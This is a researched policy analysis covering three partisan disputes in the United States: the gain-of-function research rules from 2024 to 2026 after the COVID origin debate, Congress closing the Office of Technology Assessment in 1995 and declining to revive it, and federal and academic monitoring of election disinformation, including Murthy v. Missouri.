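Polls show that the party gap over the origin of COVID-19 has varied. In March 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 37% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats thought the virus had most likely been created in a laboratory, a gap of 16 points. In a Politico–Harvard poll in mid-2021, 59% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats believed it had leaked from a laboratory, a gap of 7 points. In an *Economist*/YouGov poll in March 2023, about 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thought it had come from a laboratory in China, a gap of about 32 points.

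The polls don't measure a trend precisely because their wording differed, and creating a virus is a much stronger allegation than letting one escape. The small gap in 2021 may also reflect a cue from a Democratic leader, since President Biden had just ordered the intelligence agencies to investigate both a natural and a laboratory origin. In the two later polls, a majority of each party accepted a laboratory origin, so Democrats had probably not simply adopted the opposite of the Republican view.

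None of these questions was about whether the government should review risky experiments, and the answer to that does not depend on how COVID-19 began. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued for restrictions years before the pandemic. A laboratory leak would not necessarily implicate gain-of-function research either, because a worker can be infected by an unaltered virus collected from a bat. American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether there had been a laboratory accident, and most had low confidence in their conclusions, but almost all judged that nobody had genetically engineered the virus.

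The pandemic's origin matters to estimates of the risk. Proof that a laboratory caused it would make a risk estimate as low as Fouchier's very hard to believe, and would strengthen an already reasonable argument for oversight.

Politicians nevertheless treated the origin of COVID-19 and the regulation of gain-of-function research as one question. Trump wrote in his 2025 executive order restricting the research that COVID-19 had "revealed the risk of such practices". Some coverage that doubted the lab-leak theory made the same connection. Fierce Biotech's headline, *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*, gave readers who rejected the theory a reason to dismiss the order too.

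Support for controlling gain-of-function research was less partisan than views about Fauci or Wuhan. In May 2021 the Democratic-controlled Senate accepted by voice vote Paul's amendment to bar funding for such research in China. The Biden administration then wrote stricter rules of its own.

### The 2024 framework

The Biden administration published its framework in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the pandemic and concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan prompted it. The controversy had therefore already given advocates of oversight some of what they wanted.

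Zimmer and Mueller (2024) describe the main changes. Broad categories replaced a short list of pathogens, and the rules covered threats to crops and livestock as well as people. Universities would screen proposals first, and government agencies would review the dangerous ones. Disease surveillance and vaccine development were exempt. The framework did not create the independent regulator some campaigners wanted, and it left oversight of privately funded work largely to the universities.

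Scientists who had disagreed for years found the policy acceptable. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, objecting mainly that the public would learn too little about the experiments under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who worried about impeding useful research, was "cautiously optimistic". Anice Lowen, an influenza virologist at Emory University, called the wider scope "reasonable" but expected more reviews and delays.

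Universities had a year to prepare for the framework, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that the framework's future had been uncertain since January, pending a decision under a presidential memorandum. On 5 May, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

### The order of May 2025 and its deadlines

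In the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), Trump blamed the Biden administration for "insufficient levels of oversight". The order told officials to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. It defined the research by seven outcomes, including greater harm, easier transmission, resistance to treatment and the recreation of an extinct pathogen. An experiment met the definition if it sought or achieved at least one of these outcomes and "could result in significant societal consequences".

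The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) points out that the order's list of outcomes is similar to those in earlier policies. Those policies used the outcomes to help decide which projects needed extra oversight, while the order used them to decide which projects had to stop, making an imprecise definition a much more serious problem.

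The administration missed the order's main deadlines.

| Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 3 August 2025 | Issued 5 November 2026 |
| Replacement for the 2024 framework | 2 September 2025 | Approved 20 July 2026 |
| Strategy for research without federal funding | 1 November 2025 | Further measures left to a working group in July 2026 |

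The screening rules are meant to stop suppliers from selling dangerous genetic sequences to the wrong customers. They are stricter than the 2024 version in that the government will verify suppliers' screening instead of relying mainly on their assurances, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who briefly advised NIH on the main policy, saw no practical reason for the delay. The internal arguments he heard were about how much the public would be allowed to see and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, offers another possible explanation, that the officials responsible were busy with AI policy and vaccines.

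### Forty suspended projects

NIH acted on the order within two days by refusing new applications for the research. In June 2025 it told grant holders to report by the end of the month any current work that met the definition. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reported that Paul welcomed the notice.

In July NIH suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to a Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Britschgi found that even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the list of suspended projects, because it included research on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public but almost no research on viruses.

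Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and one of the field's fiercest critics, had called the order a "major step", but he now accused NIH's virology staff of having "simply nullified" it by failing to report their own projects. He said that dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have been on the list. His accusation would explain why the viruses were missing, but not why the tuberculosis projects were included. A definition that mentions resistance to treatment can easily cover ordinary research on bacteria unless officials enforce the requirement of serious consequences for society.

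### The policy of July 2026

Under the new policy (United States Government, 2026), the government will not fund any experiment that has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. If an experiment "could potentially" produce one, an independent review body must first check that it falls outside the ban. The policy gives no figure to separate a substantial risk from a potential one. Reviewers should also weigh the benefits for medical countermeasures against the harm, which adds a risk–benefit judgement to what looks like a flat ban.

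The policy applies to any biological agent that could harm people, animals, plants or the environment, whereas the 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus. It covers "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature, but exempts most work done purely on computers. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose its funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years.

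The table compares the four main measures.

| Measure | Scope | Who first decides whether a project is covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | NIH | About 20 projects stopped, half later exempted |
| 2017 framework | Potential pandemic pathogens | Funding agency | Three projects reviewed by 2021 |
| 2024 framework | Broad categories of pathogens | Researcher's institution | Replaced before it took effect |
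| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Researcher and institution | Awaiting full implementation; 40 projects suspended since 2025 |

The policy sets two deadlines for the agencies' detailed guidance, 120 days in one section and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adopts the shorter one, which implies a date in mid-November. The review body was due in October. NIH will lift the suspension only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed the policy as awaiting guidance and the flagged research as paused.

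### What the advocates of oversight thought

Lipsitch's reaction to the 2025 order is unusually good evidence about the effect of a political label. The order contained several things Lipsitch had long wanted, including stricter enforcement, more transparency and attention to private funding. Lipsitch said in the Harvard Chan School's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution* that "I would be 95% supportive" if the Bush or Biden administration had written it.

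Lipsitch distrusted this particular administration to carry out the order, and he cited its cuts to research funding and health agencies. Bush was also a Republican, so this was not simply a Democrat's rejection of a Republican idea. Lipsitch's distrust is closer to taint by association than to partisan coding. It is also a reasonable way to judge a vague rule, since the rule's effect depends on the people who interpret it.

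The final policy did not settle these doubts. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", as Reardon reports in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gronvall, who had been cautiously optimistic about the 2024 framework, thought the new policy was intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that it supported robust oversight but that banning such broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

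Supporters reply that scientists had their chance to regulate themselves and failed. Britschgi argues that NIH kept funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan during the 2014 pause, and that the experiments never went before the panel created in 2017. Emails obtained by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know describe an informal NIH committee that let a Wuhan proposal through in 2016 without deeper checks (*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*). ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* makes a related argument, describing the old rules as "multiple, complex and subjective".

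The evidence about referrals is the strongest part of this case. An agency that funds research has little reason to classify its own projects as dangerous, and a panel cannot review projects the agency doesn't refer to it. This supports taking the decision away from the funder, but it does not show that a ban works better than review. If Ebright is right about the virology staff, the 2025 order failed for the same reason as the earlier rules.

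The 2026 policy deals with only part of the problem. Researchers and their universities still make the first decision about whether their work poses a risk, though the new body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they report none. That body's independence is limited because the funding agencies set it up and the president's staff must approve every agency's plan for implementing the policy.

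### Paul's bill for an independent board

Under the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's text, Paul's *Risky Research Review Act* would go further by creating an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, to review proposed federal funding. Because Congress would create the board by statute, a president could not abolish it by executive order alone.

Some of the scientists in Zimmer and Mueller's 2024 report had also called for an independent agency, and a Senate committee led by Democrats approved a revised version of the bill in 2024 with support from both parties. In Pandora Report's *A Risky Review of Research* (2024), biosecurity scholars welcomed the revised board's wider range of expertise but warned that its broad conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the people best qualified to serve.

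Paul reintroduced the bill in 2025. When the new policy appeared in July 2026, its drafters acknowledged that further legislation would be needed to stop dangerous gain-of-function research by all American institutions, including privately funded work.

### What Republican sponsorship gained and cost

Gain-of-function research had been a specialist concern, but the sponsorship gave its oversight powerful support, and in 2025 a president signed an order about it in the Oval Office. The new penalties are severe, and the rules reach private funding more directly, because universities that receive federal life-science money must report privately funded gain-of-function work to the government. Campaigners had sought some of these powers for years.

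The Trump administration was faster mainly at stopping work. NIH stopped accepting new applications in two days, whereas the 2024 framework would have taken effect more than two years after the government's advisers proposed it. But the administration took over 14 months to replace that framework, and 19 months after the order researchers still did not have a complete set of rules. If Trump had let the Biden framework begin on schedule, stricter review would have applied from May 2025.

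Republican sponsorship also lost oversight some of its best-informed supporters, though it is hard to say how much of that loss was due to party. The 2026 policy is both vaguer and harsher than the 2024 framework, and a Democratic administration would have met many of the same objections if it had written the same text. Suspending tuberculosis research while bird flu work apparently continued would have embarrassed any government.

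The loss of continuity is easier to attribute to politics. The 2026 policy replaced documents from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and universities had spent a year preparing for the last of these. No general federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety, apart from controls on a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The next president could therefore discard the 2026 policy as easily as Trump discarded its predecessor, and a Democrat would have another reason to do so if voters saw it as a Republican rule.

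## The Office of Technology Assessment, an evaluation body that Congress closed

A statute would protect Rand Paul's proposed board from a president acting alone, but not from Congress. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 to assess technologies and advise congressional committees, then stopped funding it in 1995 without repealing the act. Members of both parties had considered the office highly credible four years earlier, but when the House voted on whether to keep it, support differed by 84 percentage points between the parties.

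### How the office worked

Congress wanted experts who did not answer to the president. During the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) recounts. The act therefore put the office under a board of six senators and six representatives, with three members from each party in each chamber, regardless of the size of the majority. The board appointed the director, who was a nonvoting member, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate.

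A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also start a study, and so could the director after consulting the board. Staff then worked with contractors and an outside panel to define the question. They gathered evidence, consulted experts and interest groups, and sent the draft out for peer review. The assessment was meant to inform a decision without recommending one. The process could take 18 months or more.

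In early 1995 the office had a budget of about $22 million and 190 employees, and produced around 50 publications a year, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. The law capped its staff at 143, so the higher figure may include contractors. Over its lifetime the office produced about 750 reports and papers, which the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026) estimates were typically 100 to 300 pages long.

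### Edward Kennedy and the turn to neutrality

Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading liberal Democrat, chaired the office's board in its early years, and critics suspected that the office worked for him. In *Fat City* (1980), the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that its studies concentrated on Kennedy's concerns and always agreed with his views. Democrats had doubts about the office too. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee responsible for its budget, relayed colleagues' complaints that the studies were mediocre, duplicated other agencies' work and mostly sat unused in a warehouse.

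The second director, Russell Peterson, was a former Republican governor of Delaware, which might have eased the suspicion about Kennedy. But he wanted more independence from the committees and drew up the office's own list of priorities, from space technology to productivity, as the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* describes. Legislators disliked this, and Peterson did not stay long.

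John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, kept the office out of controversy by serving the committees and offering options instead of recommendations. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), the office gradually shifted from its original aim of giving early warning about new technologies to gathering information. The change improved its reputation. In 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible, largely because of "its efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues".

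The reports made no recommendations, but they still involved judgement. As Richard Sclove argued in a later report for the Wilson Center, someone had to choose the question, the evidence and the options. A purely technical finding can also settle a political argument if one side's policy depends on a technology working.

### The missile defence studies

In 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. The next year the office published a study by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide public expectations or national policy. In 1988 a longer assessment by the office found a significant probability that such a system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Neither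 study recommended that Congress cancel the programme, but anyone who accepted their findings would have struggled to support Reagan's stated goal.

Experts from the SDI programme's office and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, disputed the accuracy of Carter's study. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also accused the Office of Technology Assessment of disclosing sensitive information and said at least one of its divisions had put "the political goal of discrediting SDI" ahead of balanced analysis. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the study. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage described the reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence.

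Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the SDI officials were defending their own programme and Gibbons had chosen the reviewers. Reviewers chosen jointly by the board's Republicans and Democrats would have been harder to dismiss. Heritage objected mainly to studies that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. The same paper called the office's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies and asked for a congressional review.

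Senator Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, went further in 1988, calling the office's SDI work "both pernicious and distorted". Missile defence continued after the office closed, and the office was still accused of bias.

### The votes of 1995

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, including Congress. The spending bill their leaders brought to the House floor in June 1995 contained no money for the office.

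Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had run the glass company Corning, led the attempt to save the Office of Technology Assessment. The office's closing report names him as chairman of its board. He proposed cutting the office's budget to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. The plan would have eliminated 50 of the 190 jobs. Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, supported the plan. Curt Weldon, one of the House's most committed advocates of missile defence, also spoke in favour of the office.

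On 21 June the House adopted Houghton's version by 228 votes to 201, then rejected the funding by 214 to 213. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two of their members who were still trying to vote, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). The leaders agreed to a new vote. Ron Packard, the Republican managing the bill, told members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed the plan, but the next day it passed by 220 to 204.

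In the Senate, the Democrat Ernest Hollings proposed a similar rescue with two Republican co-sponsors, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens. Sternberg reported in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress* that the office's director, Roger Herdman, had hoped for help from Arlen Specter, a Republican running for president. The Senate set the proposal aside by 54 to 45 on 20 July, and Specter voted with the majority.

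The table is based on the party of each member named in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) and, for the Senate, in the Congressional Record (1995). The gaps use unrounded shares.

| Vote | Republicans for keeping the office | Democrats for keeping the office | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 June 1995 | 31 of 229 (14%) | 189 of 194 (97%) | 84 points |
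| Senate, 20 July 1995 | 10 of 54 (19%) | 35 of 45 (78%) | 59 points |

These votes are an imperfect measure of opinion about the office, because some members may have been protecting the institutions that would lose money. The House plan took $16.5 million from the Library of Congress, and the Senate plan took about $7 million from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress. Ten Democrats, including Byron Dorgan and Russ Feingold, voted against the Senate plan, which would have survived if five of them had switched sides.

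The two chambers then had to agree on a single bill. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) reported that all but one of the Republicans likely to negotiate it seemed to oppose the office. The House's negotiators gave way, and the compromise passed by 305 to 101 in the House and 94 to 4 in the Senate, according to ProPublica's *H.R.1854*. President Clinton vetoed that version, but Congress still provided only enough money to close the office in an orderly way.

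### Why respect did not save it

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bruce Bimber links the behaviour of expert agencies to the structure of the institution they serve. Experts in Congress answer to many committees and both parties, so taking sides is dangerous for them. The office's neutrality won it respect but gave few legislators a strong reason to fight for it. In a passage quoted by Cato Unbound, Bimber writes that the office's role in policymaking was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies".

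The House debate supports this second point. Just after members voted on Houghton's plan, the Republican William Clinger asked for another $1.1 million for the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. A new law let members object to bills that would impose large unfunded costs on states, and Congress could not apply it without the office's estimates. Vic Fazio, a Democrat, opposed Clinger's source for the money but thought the budget office needed at least $2.5 million. Congress had no similar need for technology assessments, since it could pass any bill without one.

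But the office did have committed defenders. Thirty-one Republicans voted to save it against their Speaker's wishes. Its defenders did not control the final negotiations, and few members were willing to reject the whole spending bill over one small agency.

The dispute over the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge physics project that Congress cancelled in 1993, shows another drawback of the office's caution. Senator Connie Mack, the Republican in charge of the Senate bill, complained that the office had never reported on the collider. Hollings replied in the Congressional Record (1995) that committees had to request studies, and that the chairmen who favoured the collider did not want one. In fact, the director could also propose a study to the board, but after Peterson's experience, a director had good reason to wait for a request.

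Symbolism explains the choice to close the office better than the need for savings does. Based on figures in AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995), the office received less than 1% of Congress's $2.4 billion budget, and closing it would supply about 11% of the $200 million that Senate leaders wanted to cut. Mack's bill cut GAO by $68 million, three times the office's budget, but abolishing an agency is a simpler message than trimming one. Even Packard told the House, "I admit OTA has done a good job."

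Packard's stated reason for closing the office was that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. The Senate's appropriations committee undermined this argument when it opposed moving the office into the Congressional Research Service. It said the two had such different purposes and methods that a merger would harm the service.

The office's slow reports were a weakness, and its supporters complained about them too. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that they often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. But late reports were equally useless to both parties, so slowness cannot explain an 84-point gap.

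Hostility to the findings could explain the gap, and Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) attributes the closure to "a political grudge". Helms, who had attacked the missile defence studies, voted to end the office. Gibbons had also left in 1993 to become Clinton's science adviser, which may have made the office look closer to the Democrats. But Weldon, a strong advocate of missile defence, supported the office, and the leaders of the campaign to close it mostly talked about cost and duplication. Republican leaders probably chose the office because it was an easy symbol, and their instructions to members divided the vote more than its findings did.

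### The revival attempts and the team at GAO

The act is still law, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board, but it has repeatedly declined to. The table also includes a 2004 attempt by Representative Rush Holt, a Democrat and physicist, to build a similar centre inside GAO.

| Attempt | Money proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, centre at GAO | $30 million | Failed in the House, 115–252 |
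| Early 2010s, reopen the office | $2.5 million | Failed in the House, 164–248 |
| 2017, reopen the office | Not stated | Failed in the House, 191–236 |
| 2018, reopen the office | $2.5 million | Failed in the House, 195–217 |
| 2019, reopen the office | $6 million | Passed the House, dropped from the final law |

io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science* gives party figures for the second attempt, which imply that about 83% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans voted for it. The 2018 vote also followed party lines for the most part, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). Gingrich had left Congress in 1999, so Republicans were no longer following that Speaker. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* said they opposed revival mainly because they believed the office had been biased towards liberal policies. The office seems to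 have become more firmly party-coded after it closed.

Meanwhile, Congress gave GAO, later renamed the Government Accountability Office, a growing share of technology assessment work. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for a trial, and GAO's first assessment, published in 2002, examined the use of biometrics such as fingerprints at the border. For 2008 Congress provided $2.5 million for technology assessments. GAO had published 16 by April 2020, far fewer than OTA had, though OTA's total also included shorter papers.

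A Republican House refused to add $2.5 million for the Office of Technology Assessment to the 2019 spending bill. In the final version of the same bill, a Congress still controlled by Republicans told GAO to expand its technology assessments and encouraged it to create a more prominent office for them. Republicans could therefore accept technology assessment without reviving the old office. The office's party label may not be the only reason, because expanding GAO also avoided setting up a new agency.

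GAO created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 staff to as many as 140. The team's success has made it harder to justify reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. When the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed Congress's need for scientific advice in 2019, it recommended strengthening GAO and did not evaluate reopening the office, because Congress had spent so long building up GAO.

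The new team lacks the old office's evenly split board. As of 2020 it also had no explicit statutory authority for its assessments and relied on instructions in committee reports. An act of Congress still authorized the closed office. In 2023 Washington Monthly described the team as a small office whose growth depended on earning legislators' trust. The old office remains closed, although the Center for Study of Responsive Law was again promoting technology assessment for Congress in April 2026.

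## Monitoring election disinformation in the United States, 2018 to 2026

Disinformation is false information spread to deceive, while misinformation also includes honest mistakes. After Russian operatives used social media to interfere in the 2016 presidential election, American officials, researchers and technology companies built a loose system for finding false claims about voting and reporting them to the platforms. Few politicians objected at first. By the 2026 midterm elections, many Republicans regarded the system as censorship, and most of its federal part had closed.

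The main federal agency involved was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The bill that created it passed both chambers of Congress without a roll-call vote, and President Trump signed it in November 2018. CISA's main job is to warn governments and companies about hackers and help them secure their networks. This help matters for elections because almost 10,000 state and local offices run them, and many have no security specialist. In 2020 CISA also ran a web page called Rumor Control, which answered false claims about voting.

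Democratic and Republican voters hardly differed either. In a 2018 Pew Research Center poll, 40% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans, including independents who lean towards each party, wanted the government to restrict false information online, even if that meant some loss of freedom of information.

### How a report reached a platform

No federal agency was responsible for correcting false claims about elections spread by Americans. Four student interns at CISA noticed this gap and raised it with the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group founded in 2019 to study abuse of the internet. After consulting CISA, the Observatory formed the Election Integrity Partnership with the University of Washington, the analytics firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in July 2020, 100 days before the presidential election.

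The partnership covered false information about how to vote, attempts to frighten voters away, encouragement of fraud, and claims that delegitimised the results without good evidence. It ignored claims about a candidate's character. The Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021) describes how its 120 analysts handled a report:

1. Someone opened a "ticket", a case file that could cover one post or hundreds. Analysts opened 79% of the tickets themselves. Another 16% came from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that collected reports from election officials.
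2. A junior analyst saved the material, decided whether it was within scope and looked for a fact-check by someone else.
3. A senior analyst traced where the claim had started and how far it had spread.
4. A manager decided whether to alert a platform, consult election officials, publish a warning or keep watching.
5. The platform compared the post with its own rules and decided what to do.

In October 2020, a civil society group reported a Facebook post that gave well-meant advice about marks on ballots. The advice was wrong in some states, and people were copying it word for word. Analysts alerted Facebook and Twitter, told the Center for Internet Security so it could warn election officials, and watched the post until both platforms had replied.

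Between 3 September and 19 November the partnership processed 639 tickets within its scope, 72% of which were about claims that delegitimised the results. It shared 363 tickets with at least one outside organisation, including 220 with Twitter and 158 with Facebook. In December it used software to visit the 4,832 web addresses listed in the tickets and check what the platforms had done.

| Result | Share of addresses | Approximate number |
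|---|---|---|
| No visible action | 65% | 3,140 |
| Warning label | 21% | 1,010 |
| Removed | 13% | 630 |
| Hidden behind a warning | 1% | 50 |

The removals include posts that their authors had deleted, so the table may overstate what the platforms did. It may also understate their actions, because the software could not detect whether a platform was showing a post to fewer people. The lists also gave only examples, and a platform could have acted on other copies of the same claim.

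### From the 2020 election to the Disinformation Governance Board

On 12 November 2020, CISA and a group of election officials issued a statement calling the election "the most secure in American history". Five days later Trump, who was claiming that the Democrats had stolen the election, fired CISA's director, Christopher Krebs. Trump had appointed Krebs, so the dispute began inside a Republican administration. The firing clearly signalled to Republican voters that their party's leader saw an agency that vouched for the election as an opponent.

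The partnership's findings also mainly concerned Republicans. It listed the accounts of Trump and his family among those that had repeatedly spread false claims. Even a monitor that treats both parties alike will criticise one more often if that party's leaders make more false claims, and the party's supporters may see this as bias. The Office of Technology Assessment had faced the same difficulty with its missile defence studies, although it was judging a weapon rather than the people who promoted it.

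When Pew repeated its question in the summer of 2021, 65% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans wanted the government to restrict false information. The party gap had grown from 3 points to 37. Pew asked about false information in general, so arguments over COVID-19 probably contributed. Twitter and Facebook probably also widened the gap in October 2020 when they limited the spread of a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son, a decision critics still cite as censorship. The gap opened before the next big controversy, which was over the Disinformation Governance Board.

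The Department of Homeland Security announced the board on 27 April 2022, saying it would coordinate the department's existing work and have no power to act on its own. Republicans called it a "Ministry of Truth" and attacked its director, Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had publicly doubted the laptop story. Civil liberties groups also criticised the plan, because the board's name was alarming and the department had not published a charter for it.

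The department paused the board after three weeks and dissolved it in August. Jankowicz had resigned by then, which suggests that the board's association with her was not its only problem. Like the Policy Analysis Market, the board was shut down before it had done any work, and its sponsors explained it badly. Unlike with the market, Republicans led the attack, and they went on using the board as an example for years.

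Late in 2022 Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, gave selected journalists internal documents, which they published as the "Twitter Files". Republicans won the House that November and set up a subcommittee under Jim Jordan to investigate what its members called the weaponisation of the federal government. It subpoenaed researchers and published the partnership's tickets. According to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the inquiry intimidated junior officials and even students. In September 2023 nearly half of House Republicans voted for an unsuccessful proposal to cut CISA's budget by a quarter, although most of the budget paid for network security.

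### *Murthy v. Missouri*

In May 2022 the Republican attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration, alleging that officials had forced platforms to suppress lawful speech about COVID-19 and elections. Five individuals joined the suit. *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes them as three doctors who objected to pandemic rules, a conservative pundit and a right-leaning health activist.

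On 4 July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, wrote that the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history". He barred much of the government from many kinds of contact with the platforms. The Fifth Circuit, a conservative appeals court, narrowed the order but agreed that officials had probably violated the First Amendment. It asked whether they had tried to "coerce or significantly encourage" the platforms' decisions, according to ABC News' *The Supreme Court rules for Biden administration in a social media dispute*. The court first left CISA out of its order, then added it in October.

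In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out the order by 6 votes to 3 because none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. The platforms had their own rules and their own reasons for enforcing them, and had begun restricting such posts before many of the contacts with officials, so a plaintiff had to connect a particular official to a particular restriction. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, they also had to show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no such "concrete link" (Howe, *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*).

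Barrett also wrote that some of Doughty's findings "appear to be clearly erroneous", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Uses Biden Social Media Case To Slap Down 5th Circuit*. Doughty had found, for example, that Twitter created a streamlined process for the White House's censorship requests. In the evidence, a White House official asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter then pointed the official to a reporting portal.

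Three Republican appointees joined the three Democratic appointees in the majority, so the justices did not divide simply by party. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional", according to CyberScoop. The majority found no standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

### The case against the monitors

The critics mainly argue that a complaint from a federal official puts pressure on a platform even without an explicit threat, because the platform knows that the government can investigate it, sue it or change the laws that protect it. Fitzhenry and von Spakovsky (2024), in *Americans' Right to Speak Suffers a Body Blow From Supreme Court*, described the result as "coordinated censorship of dissenting views". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, gave this argument some support in August 2024, when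 he wrote to Jordan that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed the company to remove posts about COVID-19, including jokes.

Critics argue that the partnership let the government do what the Constitution forbids it to do directly. CISA's interns had the idea, and CISA was consulted on the plan and funded the channel election officials used to send in reports. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, also submitted tickets. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued the researchers in May 2023, alleging that they had conspired with the government to censor conservatives.

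The partnership's own figures support other objections. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only 42% of the tickets. They explained that many claims were too obscure to have been fact-checked or too vague to test, but untestable claims are poor candidates for removal. The partnership also counted some true stories as misleading because of how people framed them. It received tickets from the Democratic National Committee, but its list of reporting groups does not include the Republican National Committee.

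### The researchers' defence

The researchers reply that they were private citizens using their own right to speak, and that the platforms were free to ignore them and usually did. Renée DiResta, who helped run the partnership, says it invited reports from both parties' national committees. It also published its findings as it went along, which is evidence against the claim that it was a secret censorship programme.

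DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, complains most about a figure of 22 million tweets. After the election, the researchers counted that many tweets spreading the most viral rumours. Mike Benz, a former Trump official, claimed they had got all of these tweets censored, and the claim spread to journalists, Musk and Congress. The figure is more than 4,500 times the number of addresses in the tickets. America First Legal said the researchers had "tracked" 22 million posts, which was closer to the truth but sounded just as sinister.

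DiResta also says that Doughty's 2023 opinion four times attributed to her a statement she had never made about getting around legal limits on the government.

### What the court records support

The suit against the researchers produced the best evidence about the partnership, because Doughty let the plaintiffs demand documents before he ruled. The plaintiffs were the health activist Jill Hines and Jim Hoft, founder of the right-wing website The Gateway Pundit, who had both sued in *Murthy*. On 1 July 2026 Doughty dismissed the case for lack of standing. Although he had seen a massive attack on free speech in 2023, he now agreed that the documents had "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for concluding that the researchers had coerced a platform into censoring the plaintiffs.

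Hines's material appeared in one ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. The Gateway Pundit appeared in 19. Platforms answered some of these tickets by saying the post broke no rule, and others by saying they were reviewing it or had acted. In one case, Facebook had applied a label before the researchers contacted it.

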